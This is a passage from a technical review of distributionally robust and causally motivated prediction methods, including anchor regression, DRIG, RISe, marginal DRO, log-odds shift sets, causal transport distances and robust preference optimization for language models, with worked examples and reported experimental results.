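For each such δ, the error is at most γ · E[(u·s)²] + E[(u·ε)²], which is L(β). The shift δ = √γ · s is in the set and reaches this bound, so minimizing L(β) minimizes the worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as those seen in training and up to √γ times as large. If the environments never differed in some direction, the right-hand side is zero there, and the set contains no shift in that direction for any γ.

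The linear model with X₁ and X₂ shows how γ works. As before, X₁ and the noises in Y and X₂ have variance 1. Half the patients come from a hospital that adds 1 to X₂, and half from one that subtracts 1. The loss for weights b₁ and b₂ is

(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + (1 − b₂)² + b₂² + γb₂²

It is smallest at b₂ = 1/(2 + γ) and b₁ = 1 − b₂. The table gives the mean squared error when a new hospital adds 1, 2 or 10 to X₂.

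| Model | Weights on X₁ and X₂ | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 11.67 |
| γ = 4 | 0.83, 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 3.50 |
| γ = 100 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Cause only (γ → ∞) | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each finite γ gives the best model for shifts of size √γ. At γ = 4, the model's loss is 0.08 higher on hospitals like the training ones but 0.17 lower when the shift doubles.

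As γ grows, the mean residuals become equal in all environments. This invariant solution is the causal one in the table, but not in general. If the hospitals had shifted X₁ by the same amounts as X₂, the weights would tend to 1/3 and 1/3. With these weights, the mean residual is zero in both hospitals and stays zero however much the two shifts grow together, but a shift in X₂ alone increases the error. Two environments put only one constraint on the weights. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) also shows this with its own example.

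### Using changes in variance

Anchor regression uses only differences in means. If the second hospital has a less precise instrument for X₂, the readings spread out more but their mean stays the same, so the anchor penalty is zero. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb address this in *Causality-oriented robustness* with a method called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It requires a reference environment, numbered 0, in which the noise is smallest, and minimizes

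R₀ + γ · Σₑ ωₑ(Rₑ − R₀)

where Rₑ is the squared error in environment e and the weights ωₑ add up to 1. At γ = 0 this is ordinary regression on the reference environment, and at γ = 1 it is ordinary regression on all the data.

Suppose the noise in X₂ has variance 1 in the reference hospital and 3 in the other, and the two hospitals count equally. Anchor regression gives X₂ a weight of 1/3 at every γ. For DRIG, the average excess error is b₂², so the loss is the same as in the anchor example and the weight is again 1/(2 + γ). At γ = 4 the weight is 1/6, which is best when the variance of the noise may rise to 5. That is four times as far above the reference variance as the training average of 2.

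More generally, DRIG minimizes the worst-case error over all changes in the noise whose second moments exceed those of the reference environment by at most γ times the average excess in training. The changes can affect the outcome and hidden variables as well as the features. DRIG is equivalent to anchor regression when the environments differ only in their means, but protects against changes in more directions when some variances differ too. The proof of the guarantee, like the one for anchor regression, requires a linear model.

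### Nine intensive-care databases

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on data from about 400,000 patients, combined from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. The models predicted four outcomes: circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, blood lactate 4 hours ahead, and blood creatinine 24 hours ahead.

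Besides the linear method, they used a new one called anchor boosting. Boosting builds a prediction from many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. Anchor boosting fits each new tree to the gradient of the anchor loss, so the trees also reduce the differences in mean residual between databases. The proof for linear models doesn't cover anchor boosting.

The researchers used six of the databases as a core, and to test on any one of them, they trained on the other five. They used three more databases only for testing because they expected these to be the most different. One came from a network of hospitals around Chicago and had sparser records, one came from a Chinese children's hospital, and one covered a Chinese hospital's patients with suspected infections. The anchor was the database a patient came from.

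The gains were small and uneven. For creatinine, anchor boosting lowered the squared error by about 1% on four of the nine databases and by about 3% for the children's hospital. The linear method lowered it by 1% to 3% on three databases. For kidney injury, boosting improved the area under the precision-recall curve, a common measure for rare events, by about 1% on some databases and 4% for the children's hospital. Error differed between hospitals by much more than any of these gains.

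Londschien and colleagues argue that the percentages understate the benefit. They asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model from its own data alone. For creatinine, the anchor penalty at best roughly doubled this number, on one database with boosting and on three with the linear method. For the children's hospital, where the percentage gain was largest, it stayed below 100 patients.

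A hospital may not get even these gains, because they depend on choosing γ well. Leaving out one training database at a time and testing on it usually selected a γ between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three unusual ones. Choosing γ from prior knowledge of the size of the shift is no easier in practice. In the linear models, a tenfold increase in the ordinary penalty on the weights lowered the best γ about tenfold, so a given γ no longer corresponded to a fixed size of shift.

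The choice of anchor seemed to matter less. The penalty still helped on some databases when the anchor was a patient's diagnosis codes, which hospitals usually assign at the end of a stay. These codes partly result from the patient's condition, so they violate the assumption that the other variables in the model don't affect the anchor.

For five of the six core databases, a boosted model trained on the other hospitals' data predicted about as well as one trained on 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the database and outcome. For the children's hospital, the external model only matched one trained on about 100 local patients when predicting lactate or creatinine. With intermediate amounts of local data, refitting the external model on the local data worked best. Once a hospital had between 10,000 and 50,000 patients of its own, the external data added nothing.

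### Directions that training never showed

All the guarantees so far assume that deployment shifts only in directions in which the training environments differed. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2024) ask what a designer can still guarantee when this assumption fails. In their model, the features are X = A + η and the outcome is Y = β*·X + ξ. Only the shift A changes between environments. The noises η and ξ may be correlated, for example because of a hidden common cause.

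A shift in the features moves the outcome through β*, so the training data reveal β* only in directions where the environments differ. In the other directions, many values of β* fit the data equally well, and each implies a different robust risk. The robust risk is therefore only partly identified, and even unlimited data from the same environments would not determine it. Kostin and colleagues take the worst case over both the possible shifts and all the values of β* that fit the training data. They must also assume a limit on the length of β*, since otherwise the worst case could be infinite.

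Suppose, for example, that two features are uncorrelated in the reference environment, each with variance 1, and that the training environments differ only in the first feature. Ordinary regression gives the second feature a weight of 0.5 and has an error of 1 in the reference environment. This weight may come from a real effect on the outcome, a hidden common cause, or both. An expert can say only that the real effect is between −1 and 1.

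If the second feature rises by 2 in deployment and its real effect is −1, the outcome falls by 2 while the regression's prediction rises by 1. This adds 3² = 9 to the error, for a total of 10. A model that ignores the second feature has an error of 1.25 in the reference environment, and the shift can add at most 2² = 4, for a total of 5.25. No linear model has a better guarantee against shifts of this size. Anchor regression keeps the second feature's weight at 0.5 for every γ, because that feature does not contribute to the differences between the training environments.

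The best weight changes gradually with the size of the unseen shift. It is 0.2 if the second feature can shift by only 0.5, and reaches zero when the shift can be about 0.7. In general, the optimal model ignores the unseen directions once the possible shift is large enough. Its guarantee still worsens in proportion to the square of the shift, while the guarantee for seen directions levels off. The worst-case errors of ordinary regression and anchor regression generally grow faster, in this example more than twice as fast.

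Kostin and colleagues also compared the methods on single-cell gene-expression data. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. The training data combined untreated cells with cells in which an experimenter had suppressed one of the three predictors. The test data mixed cells with the same intervention and cells with interventions on the other predictors, in four proportions. When all the test cells had the intervention seen in training, anchor regression and DRIG did best. When at least a third of the test cells had new interventions, both methods did worse than ordinary regression. The new method, which limits reliance on unseen directions, did best in these cases, and its advantage grew with the share of new interventions.

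That is a more serious problem than a guarantee that is too weak, because a designer who expects familiar shifts and gets new ones may be worse off with anchor regression than with no robust method. However, the experiment gave each model only one kind of intervention to learn from, which is a hard case for methods that rely on variety among environments.

### Synthetic environments and weaker assumptions

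Two papers from late 2026 try to reduce these methods' requirements. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) start from a single training distribution with no environment labels. They create artificial environments by reweighting the data according to a model's own predictions, for example by keeping only cases with predictions below a threshold. If the outcome is a function g₀ of its causes plus noise, and the noise is independent of g₀, the mean squared error of g₀ is the same in every artificial environment.

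A model that relies on effects of the outcome may fail this check. Their penalty measures the failure at each threshold t and averages the result over the distribution of predictions:

T(g) = average over t of ( E[r² · 1{g(X) ≤ t}] − E[r²] · P(g(X) ≤ t) )²

Here 1{g(X) ≤ t} is 1 when the prediction is at most t and 0 otherwise. If the error is 1 in the lower half of the predictions and 3 in the upper half, the term at the median is (0.5 − 2 × 0.5)² = 0.25. Training minimizes the squared error plus λT(g).

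In a linear simulation, the outcome had one cause and one effect. Ordinary regression had an error of 2.86 on data like the training data, and between 8.93 and 13.86 after three changes to how the effect was generated. With a very large λ, the new method nearly recovered the causal function and had an error of about 4.0 throughout.

Yang and colleagues had given the noise two peaks because the method can fail when all the variables are jointly Gaussian. In the running example with Gaussian noise, the regression (X₁ + X₂)/2 has an error of 0.5 at every predicted value, so its penalty is zero and no λ would rule it out. More generally, the method finds the causal function only if no other function both passes the check and makes predictions correlated with the noise in the outcome, a condition that cannot be confirmed from a single distribution.

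A worst-case guarantee also holds for any finite λ, but it covers only shifts that change how common each level of prediction is and keep the distribution of the outcome given the features the same. Protection against a change in an effect of the outcome, as in the simulation, therefore depends on recovering the causal function.

λ is also difficult to choose. In a nonlinear simulation with a neural network, the best of the tested values was 100 when the noise in the effect tripled, and 5,000 when the effect changed sign. The fitted function was closest to the causal one at 100 and 500, and at 10,000 it was further away than with ordinary training. When several environments are available, Yang and colleagues compute the penalty within each one and add it to the DRIG loss. On gene-expression data, this combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings. But they tuned the comparison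 with knowledge of the test shifts, so a designer who hasn't seen the deployment data may choose a less suitable penalty and get worse results.

Berarducci and colleagues keep two real environments but drop the linear causal model and the reference environment. They describe each environment by its second moments, the average products of all pairs of variables, because these determine the squared error of any linear model. Their shift set contains every distribution whose second moments lie below the average of the two environments plus γ/2 times the absolute difference between them. (The absolute difference makes changes in either direction count as possible increases.) The worst-case error over this set has an exact formula:

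½(R₁ + R₂) + (γ/2) · D(β)

R₁ and R₂ are the errors in the two environments. D(β) measures how far the weights β are from the point where a small change in them would affect both errors equally. At γ = 0, the method is ordinary regression that gives both environments equal importance. As γ grows, the weights move towards the point where D(β) is zero.

Without the causal model, the guarantee applies to a wider range of data, but the limiting weights may not be causal. In one simulation, the second environment also changed the outcome directly. The causal weights were 1 and 0, but the method's weights tended to 0.44 and −0.92. The second variable was an effect of the outcome, and its large weight was useful because the variable carried information about the change. The set still expands only in directions where the two environments differ, so the problem of unseen directions remains.

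Berarducci and colleagues tested the method on gene-expression data with 11,485 untreated cells and 1,120 cells in which experimenters had intervened on one of four predictor genes. They chose γ by cross-validation on these training cells alone and then predicted the outcome gene under 417 new interventions. Ordinary regression had lower error than the method in about 75% of them, although the differences were mostly small. By their approximate classification, fewer than half of the new interventions (198) lay inside the shift set, and 121 of those were already inside it at γ = 0.

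With 100 training cells per environment, the result reversed, and ordinary regression was better in 23% of the interventions. The robust method also avoided some of the largest errors, including some under interventions outside its shift set. The guarantee doesn't cover those interventions, so part of this gain probably came from less overfitting.

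## Bounded interventions on chosen mechanisms

Anchor regression limits the size of a shift, but the training environments determine its direction. A designer who has a causal graph can instead specify which mechanism may change and by how much. In the clinic, for example, the designer could assume that doctors' testing habits may change somewhat but the disease rate will not.

### A limit on variables without causes

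Singh and colleagues call their version of this idea RISe, short for Robustness with Intersection Sets. Let Z be the variables that the selection node points to, V all the variables together, and ν a new distribution for Z. The shift set is

U = {Q : Q = P(V | do(Z ~ ν)) and D(ν ‖ P(Z)) ≤ δ}

Here do(Z ~ ν) stands for an intervention that draws Z from ν. The set also excludes any case that has zero probability in training. Singh and colleagues need two assumptions to work with it:

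- The causal graph has no loops and no unmeasured confounding, so it includes every common cause of the variables in it.
- The variables in Z have no parents except the selection node.

A variable without parents has a very simple mechanism, namely its own distribution P(Z). The intervention replaces that factor and no other:

Q(V) = ν(Z) × P(the other variables | Z)

This expression contains no causal quantities, so the designer can estimate the robust risk from training data alone. The density ratio of a whole case is ν(z)/P(z), because the second factor cancels. For an f-divergence, the distance between Q and P therefore equals the distance between ν and P(Z). This is why RISe is the intersection of the adversarial set of radius δ and the interventional set for Z.

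The second assumption limits the set to shifts in variables that nothing in the graph causes, such as an older population or a higher disease rate. This excludes many shifts, including a new testing policy at the clinic, because doctors decide on a test partly according to whether the patient is sick. Singh and colleagues also define the set for variables with parents in the graph, but they leave the computation for prediction problems to later work.

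### Worst-case groups instead of worst-case patients

If D is the CVaR divergence, which caps the density ratio at 1/α, RISe gives the same problem as *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, in which Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong reweight only the features. They call the method marginal DRO. Let μ(z) be the average loss among cases with Z = z. The robust risk is then

R = min over η of { η + E_P[(μ(Z) − η)₊]/α }

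This is the CVaR formula for the joint distribution, except that the average loss μ(Z) replaces the individual loss ℓ. The opponent can therefore make a kind of patient more common, but can't pick out the patients of that kind for whom the model happened to be wrong.

Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients are under 65 and 20% are older, and a model is wrong about 10% of the younger patients and 30% of the older ones. Its overall error is 14%. If α is 0.5, the opponent can at most double the share of older patients, to 40%, which raises the error to 18%. An opponent who can reweight the joint distribution can double the share of mistakes, to 28%, without changing the age distribution. If the age distribution can change without limit, the worst case is a hospital with only older patients, where the error is 30%.

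The joint robust risk is always at least as high as the marginal one, and Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong show that it is strictly higher unless the features determine the outcome. They connect this to "gerrymandering", in which a method protects groups whose losses are high only because of random noise.

But marginal DRO is harder to compute, because nobody observes μ(z). If Z is a continuous measurement, each value may occur only once, and a single patient's loss is a poor estimate of the average loss for patients with that value. Using it in place of μ(z) would give the joint problem again. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong instead assume that μ changes smoothly, so that similar patients have similar average losses, and derive an upper bound on the robust risk. The estimator that Singh and colleagues take from this work has a variable for every pair of training examples, or four million variables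 for 2,000 examples.

The bound can also require a lot of data. In the squared version that Singh and colleagues use, the guaranteed error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of variables in Z. Halving this error takes four times as much data if Z has one variable and about two thousand times as much if it has ten. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong suspect that this is too pessimistic, since their method did well in tests with many variables. They report good performance on unseen subpopulations when predicting text similarity, wine quality and reoffending.

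A designer may choose to include only some of the features in Z, such as the country where a photograph was taken. The rest of the distribution given Z then has to stay the same, which the first RISe assumption justifies. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong give an example where this assumption probably fails. A model predicts reoffending from the type of crime, and the groups of interest are racial groups. Income and location also affect reoffending and differ between the groups, but the data don't include them, so the same type of crime may carry a different risk of reoffending in each group. For such cases they derive a further upper bound, which is looser when the unmeasured variables have a stronger effect on the loss.

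### What the tests of RISe measured

Singh and colleagues tested RISe on one prediction problem and four decision problems, using the CVaR divergence throughout. In these experiments δ, like α above, is the smallest share a subpopulation can have, so a smaller δ means a larger set and more robustness.

The prediction problem used synthetic data with one cause and one effect of the outcome. The outcome rose with the square of the cause. Cases with a negative cause were a minority in training and became more common across the test sets. RISe had a low error for both small and large shifts when it allowed only the cause to shift, within a limit. ERM was best when the shift was small but got worse as the shift grew. Joint DRO had a high error. A version of RISe that also let the effect shift had a high error too, though lower than that of joint DRO.

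The model that used only the cause did worst, even though only the cause's distribution had changed. This happened because every model in the test was a straight line through the origin, which cannot fit a quadratic relationship. The theorem in favour of direct causes requires the true conditional mean, which no model in the test could represent. Singh and colleagues chose this mismatch on purpose. They also show that RISe and the causal model reach the same solution when the model is well specified, the loss is squared error and the outcome has no effects in the graph. The test is therefore evidence for using RISe when the models are too simple.

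They also tuned every method, including the value of δ, separately for each test set. This compares the methods at their best, but a designer who has not seen the deployment data can't tune this way.

The other four tests concern off-policy evaluation, which uses records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how well a different policy would do. Singh and colleagues first weight each record by the probability of its treatment under the new policy divided by the probability under the old one. They then find the worst average outcome over the permitted changes in the patients.

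In a synthetic version with two patient features, they compared each method's estimate with the policy's true value in the new population. With δ = 0.8, the density ratio could be at most 1.25. Assuming no shift gave the most accurate estimate when the populations were similar, RISe was most accurate for moderate shifts, and joint DRO was most accurate for large ones. Joint DRO probably did best on large shifts because its set was larger, not because it described the shift better, so naming the right variable does not help much if the limit on its shift is too tight.

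The most realistic test used a policy for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The dataset covers 5,528 patients and includes the best dose for each, so the researchers could check the policy's decisions. The policy did worse for patients whose race was unknown, so they made test populations with progressively fewer patients whose race was recorded. RISe estimated the policy's accuracy better than joint DRO and better than a method that corrects only for the change in policy. The mean squared error was about 0.7 for joint DRO and 0.1 for an estimate that assumed no shift, both too large to fit on the paper's plot. But the researchers created this shift by removing patients based on one feature, which is the kind of change RISe assumes.

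In the last two tests, each decision affects the next state. The state has several features, and the designer limits how far the transition probabilities of some of them may change. The opponent chooses a new distribution separately for each state-action pair, and the robust Bellman equation, a standard recursive calculation, gives the policy's lowest long-run value.

One of these tests used a 6-by-6 grid with a cliff along one edge. An agent loses 1 point per step and 100 for falling off, and sometimes slips towards the cliff. Besides the agent's position, the state includes a random number unrelated to its actions. RISe allowed shifts only in how the agent moves, while joint DRO also allowed shifts in the random number. The other test used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 1,440 states, in which patients gain a point if they leave intensive care and lose one if they die. RISe allowed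 shifts only in how glucose levels change. The table gives the estimated value of a fixed policy.

| Test | No shift | Joint DRO | RISe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff, δ = 0.8 | −1136 | −1222 | −1191 |
| Cliff, δ = 0.4 | −1136 | −1448 | −1416 |
| Sepsis, δ = 0.8 | −0.037 | −0.939 | −0.662 |

The sepsis figures come from the paper's table. According to the paper's text, the value fell by 21 times with joint DRO and 14 times with RISe, but the figures in the table give about 25 and 18. These ratios mean little in any case, because they are relative to a number so close to zero. The RISe figure also varied much more between the ten runs, with a reported spread of 0.148 compared with 0.006 for joint DRO.

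RISe is less pessimistic in both tests, as expected from a smaller set with the same δ. Neither test compares the estimates with the policy's value in an environment that has actually shifted, so they can't show which estimate is more accurate. On the cliff the difference is small because most of the possible harm comes from the agent's movement, which both sets allow to change. In the sepsis test, even RISe gives a very low value for a limit of 1.25. One likely reason is that the limit applies again at every step. If the opponent uses the full limit ten times in a row, the probability of that sequence of events grows by a factor of 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.

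A later paper, *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025), replaces the single divergence limit with structural equations that give each variable its own range of plausible mechanisms.

### Changing a decision but not the patients

To cover a new testing policy, the set has to limit changes in a conditional distribution. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, do this for the evaluation of a fixed model. The user sorts the variables into three groups: immutable variables Z, whose distribution must stay the same, mutable variables W, whose distribution given Z may change, and the remaining variables, which follow from the others as before. The joint distribution is then

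P(Z) × P(W | Z) × P(the rest | W, Z)

and only the middle factor shifts. If W is the decision to order a test and Z contains everything doctors use to make it, the shift is a change in medical practice with the same patients. This interpretation depends on Z including enough variables to account for any confounding between W and its effects.

The method looks for the subpopulation of share α with the highest average loss, under two rules. It can select cases only by their values of W and Z, and it must select the same share α at every value of Z. The second rule keeps the distribution of Z fixed. If μ(w, z) is the average loss given W and Z, the robust risk is

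R = E_P[ η(Z) + (μ(W, Z) − η(Z))₊/α ]

Marginal DRO used a single threshold η to separate the selected cases from the others. Here each value z of Z has its own threshold η(z), set so that a share α of the cases with that value lies above it. If Z is empty, the formula is the same as for marginal DRO.

At the clinic, disease is immutable and testing is mutable. Take α = 0.6. Classifier A is wrong about the 27% of sick patients who are not tested and the 27% of healthy patients who are. The worst subpopulation includes all these patients, who make up 0.27/0.6 = 45% of it. Doctors in this subpopulation test 55% of the sick and 45% of the healthy, and half the patients are still sick. A's error is therefore 45%, while B's stays at 50%.

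Subbaswamy and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a real diagnostic model, also with a share of 0.6. The worst subpopulation had a very different mix of ages from the original when they let the distribution of all the features shift, but the same mix when they let only the ordering of tests shift.

The researchers also give an estimator for the robust risk. Flexible machine-learning models can estimate the unknown functions μ and η, but their errors shrink slowly and would bias the result. The estimator therefore splits the data into parts, fits μ and η on all but one, applies them to the part left out, and repeats this for each part. For every selected case, it then adds a correction equal to the actual loss minus the predicted loss, all divided by α. With this correction, the error of the final estimate shrinks like 1/√n under the researchers' conditions, even if the errors of the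 fitted functions shrink more slowly. This also allows confidence intervals, which matter to a regulator or hospital with only one dataset.

Like other reweighting methods, this one can't cover kinds of cases that are absent from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of data from an emergency department, which lack some events that happen only in an intensive care unit because they cannot happen in the emergency department.

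A different objection, from Thams and colleagues, is that it is hard to know what share α is plausible. In the clinic, any share below 0.27 still allows the absurd policy of testing only the healthy, even though the disease rate is now fixed. That includes the worst 20% of cases, which a designer might think is a moderate choice.

The cap also allows much larger absolute changes in the frequency of common events than of rare ones. With α = 0.5, a test that doctors order for 1% of patients can rise to at most 2%, but a test they order for half of patients can shift to all patients or none.

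### Shifts in the log odds

Thams and colleagues instead describe each permitted change by a few numbers. For a yes-or-no variable W with direct causes Z, the new mechanism is

log odds of W given z, after the shift = log odds of W given z, before the shift + s(z; t)

The designer chooses the function s, and t is a list of parameters, all zero when nothing changes. If s is simply t, every patient's log odds of being tested change by the same amount. If s is t₁ for sick patients and t₀ for healthy ones, the testing rates of the two groups can change separately. An increase of 2 in the log odds turns a rate of 1% into 7% and a rate of 50% into 88%. No finite change in the log odds can move a rate to 0 or 100%.

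The shift set contains every distribution for which the length of t is at most some radius ρ. For the clinic with separate parameters and ρ = 1, the worst shift for classifier A lowers the log odds of being tested by 0.71 for the sick and raises them by 0.71 for the healthy. Doctors then test 57% of the sick and 43% of the healthy, and A is wrong about 43% of patients. With ρ = 2, they test 40% of the sick and 60% of the healthy, and A's error is 60%. A designer who thinks testing is unlikely to rise for one group and fall for the other can replace the circle with an ellipse that allows large changes shared by both groups but only small differences between the groups' changes.

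The same construction works for any mechanism in the exponential family, which includes all categorical variables and the normal distribution. For a normal distribution, the shift can be a change in the mean. Several mechanisms can shift at once, and the designer has to model only those that do. For example, the method can handle a change in who appears in photographs without a model of how the images are produced.

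For a given t, it is possible to estimate the new loss by importance sampling, which means weighting each case in the data by its density ratio. But when a few cases have very large weights, the estimate becomes unreliable. The loss as a function of t can also have many peaks, so finding the highest one is generally a hard problem. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss by a quadratic function near t = 0:

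E_t[ℓ] ≈ E_P[ℓ] + g·t + ½ t·Ht

Here g contains the slopes of the loss and H its curvatures. Both are averages over the training distribution, so they require no density ratios. When a single number t shifts the log odds of W equally for everyone,

g = E_P[cov(ℓ, W | Z)]

H = E_P[cov(ℓ, (W − E_P[W | Z])² | Z)]

where cov is the covariance among cases with the same Z. In the clinic, an extra test makes A wrong if the patient is healthy and right if the patient is sick. These effects cancel, so g is zero, and H works out at 0.091. The approximate error is therefore 0.27 + 0.045t². At t = 1 both this formula and the exact calculation give 31%. At t = 2 the formula gives 45% and the true error is 39%. At t = 4 the formula gives almost 100%, when the true error is 48%. The approximation is useful only for fairly small shifts.

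The trust-region problem is to find the largest value of a quadratic function within a ball. Fast algorithms solve it exactly, even when the function curves upwards in some directions. The quadratic approximation is also exact for certain linear models with normally distributed noise, the setting of anchor regression.

Thams and colleagues tested the method on a network that classifies faces as male or female. They don't endorse the task, but chose it because researchers often use it to study bias. They used a causal graph of attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick, and an image generator trained on CelebA to produce a face for each combination of attributes. Because the images were synthetic, they could measure the network's real accuracy under any shift by generating new ones. The shift had 31 parameters, one for each combination of an attribute's causes, and a radius of 2. They repeated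 the search on 100 validation sets and compared it with a search that maximized the importance-sampling estimate.

| | Quadratic approximation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the shift | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy after the shift found | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| Actual accuracy after the shift found | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Average search time | 0.01 seconds | 2.14 seconds |

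The quadratic approximation found the more harmful shift in 96 of the 100 repetitions. The search with importance sampling seems to have chosen shifts whose estimated damage was high mainly by chance, since the network was almost seven percentage points more accurate on them than predicted. Both methods were about equally accurate when estimating the effect of the shift found with the quadratic approximation, so the advantage of the quadratic approximation came from the search.

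A typical shift also indicated what the network relied on. It raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%. The network did worse under this shift than under any of 400 random shifts of the same size. A 3.8-point drop is mild, but the average drop was 23 points with a radius of 8.

This approach works only for recorded variables. It can change how often bald women appear in photographs, but it can't represent a new camera that makes every face look different. It also doesn't train a more robust model, so a developer who finds that a classifier depends on lipstick still has to decide what to do about it.

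### Transport distances that follow a causal graph

The sets so far reweight cases that occur in training. To include new cases, a designer can use a transport distance, but the ordinary one ignores the mechanisms. When it moves a case, the new value of one variable may depend on anything else in the case, including its effects. Visentin and Cheridito (2025), in *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows*, study a distance that allows only transport plans consistent with a causal graph G. For each variable, the plan has to have the form

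X′ᵢ = gᵢ(Xᵢ, PAᵢ, PA′ᵢ, Uᵢ)

A prime marks the altered case, and the noise terms Uᵢ are independent. A variable's new value can therefore depend only on its own old value and on the old and new values of its parents. The plan must also meet this condition with old and new swapped.

Visentin and Cheridito show why the difference matters with an example. Let X be ε or −ε with equal probability, where ε is a tiny positive number, and let X cause Y, which is 1 if X is positive and −1 if X is negative. X then predicts Y perfectly. In a second distribution, X is always 0 and a coin toss decides whether Y is 1 or −1, so the best prediction of Y has a squared error of 1. An ordinary transport plan can turn the first distribution into the second by moving X a distance of ε and leaving Y unchanged. An ordinary transport set can therefore contain a distribution in which a coin toss has replaced the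 mechanism for Y, however small the set's radius.

The causal distance between these two distributions does not vanish as ε shrinks. Going backwards, from X = 0 to ±ε, the plan has to pick the sign of X without using Y. Half the time the sign is wrong and the plan has to move Y by 2, so it moves Y by at least 1 on average for every ε. Visentin and Cheridito prove that, for a broad class of losses, a small change in this distance always means a small change in the lowest loss that a model based on direct causes can achieve.

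However, they use the distance to train a generator of synthetic data that follows the graph, not to build a shift set with a radius. In simulations with ten variables, models trained on this generator's data had a lower worst-case error under random interventions than models trained on data from generators that ignored the graph. Their robustness theorem extends a familiar result to losses beyond squared error. It favours predicting from direct causes when interventions on the other variables are unlimited.

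One of Visentin and Cheridito's results supports limiting the interventions considered. A regression on all the variables beat a regression on the causes when interventions were weak. As interventions became stronger, the first regression's worst-case error grew quickly, but its median error hardly changed. They conclude that models which ignore causal structure can be nearly optimal when a designer expects only mild shifts.

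Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, build a shift set from a causal distance. They use the structural equations as well as the graph. The graph shows which variables respond when a cause changes, and the equations also give the size of the response, so the set can leave out more unrealistic combinations. The causal constraints are difficult to enforce exactly, so they propose a version that replaces them with a penalty and has an efficient algorithm. The designer has to know or estimate the equations, which is a stronger requirement than knowing the graph.

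### Separate limits in preference training

The same idea of one limit per factor has reached the training of language models. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a model learns from pairs of responses to a prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response as better. The margin m measures how much more the trained model favours the marked response than a reference model does, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, split the data distribution within each group of users or topics into factors:

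P(prompt) × P(responses | prompt) × P(preference | prompt, responses)

They don't draw a causal graph, but the factors follow the order in which such data arise. The pairs of responses stay fixed, and three things can shift, each with its own radius:

- **Groups.** The shares of the groups may change, up to a limit on the total change. If every radius within the groups is zero, the method is Group DRO with a limit on the shares.
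- **Prompts.** The opponent may move the embedding of a prompt, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The cost is half the squared distance, and changing the responses has an infinite cost.
- **Preferences.** The opponent may reverse up to a share ρ of the preferences for any pair of responses.

The last of these has a simple formula. As with label flips in logistic regression, a reversal raises the loss by m, so the opponent reverses a preference only when m is positive:

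worst-case loss = log(1 + exp(−m)) + ρ(m)₊

In ordinary DPO, increasing the margin always lowers the loss. With the extra term, the loss is lowest at a finite margin, log((1 − ρ)/ρ), where ρ is the assumed rate of reversals and is below one half. At ρ = 0.05 this margin is 2.9, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the recorded preference, so training does not push the model's confidence above that level.

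Each training step moves the prompt embeddings to raise the loss, gives more weight to groups with high losses, and then updates the model. Jian and Yang prove that the distance between the trained parameters and the best ones shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4), where n is the size of the smallest group. Halving that distance therefore takes about sixteen times as much data from that group.

They tested the method on prompts from a collection of texts about emotions. They clustered the prompts into six groups, changed each group's share, replaced words with synonyms, and changed the reward function that determined which response was better. The table gives the accuracy in the worst group, in percent, for a model with half a billion parameters. WDPO is an earlier method with a single transport limit on the whole preference distribution.

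| Method | No shift | Groups | Prompts | Preferences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.78 | 76.15 | 76.98 | 78.16 | 76.40 |
| WDPO | 84.13 | 78.90 | 82.20 | 81.46 | 78.76 |
| TPO, prompt limit only | 83.77 | 80.43 | 81.05 | 83.03 | 79.65 |
| TPO, all limits | 85.12 | 81.65 | 82.56 | 82.34 | 79.94 |

The full method beat WDPO under every shift, which fits the argument for separate limits. But using only the limit on prompts gave nearly all of the gain under the combined shift and did better than the full method when preferences changed. The largest improvement over DPO came with no shift, so some of the benefit may come from general protection against overfitting.

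In another test, Jian and Yang reversed some of the training preferences and kept the test data clean. A method designed for random errors did best when the reversals were random, but TPO did best at high rates of reversal when an attacker targeted the pairs with the clearest preferences. They also trained three larger models and ran them on six general benchmarks. In the largest model, the instruction-following score rose from 75.4 to 79.6 at ρ = 0.005, and more than half of that gain also appeared at ρ = 0. Most other scores changed by less than 1.5 points.

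The separate limits have their own drawbacks. With six groups, a designer could have to set as many as thirteen radii: one for the shares of the groups, and one for prompts and one for preferences in each group. The set also lets all three factors reach their worst values at once, even if this is unlikely in practice.

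## How the methods fared on shifts that happened

Many of the tests described so far, including those of RISe and the face classifier, used shifts that the researchers created themselves. Real differences between hospitals, states or cameras may not match any method's assumptions. Since 2020, several large studies have compared robust methods with ordinary training on such differences. Ordinary training usually did at least as well, and researchers disagree about why.

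### Image classifiers and small perturbations

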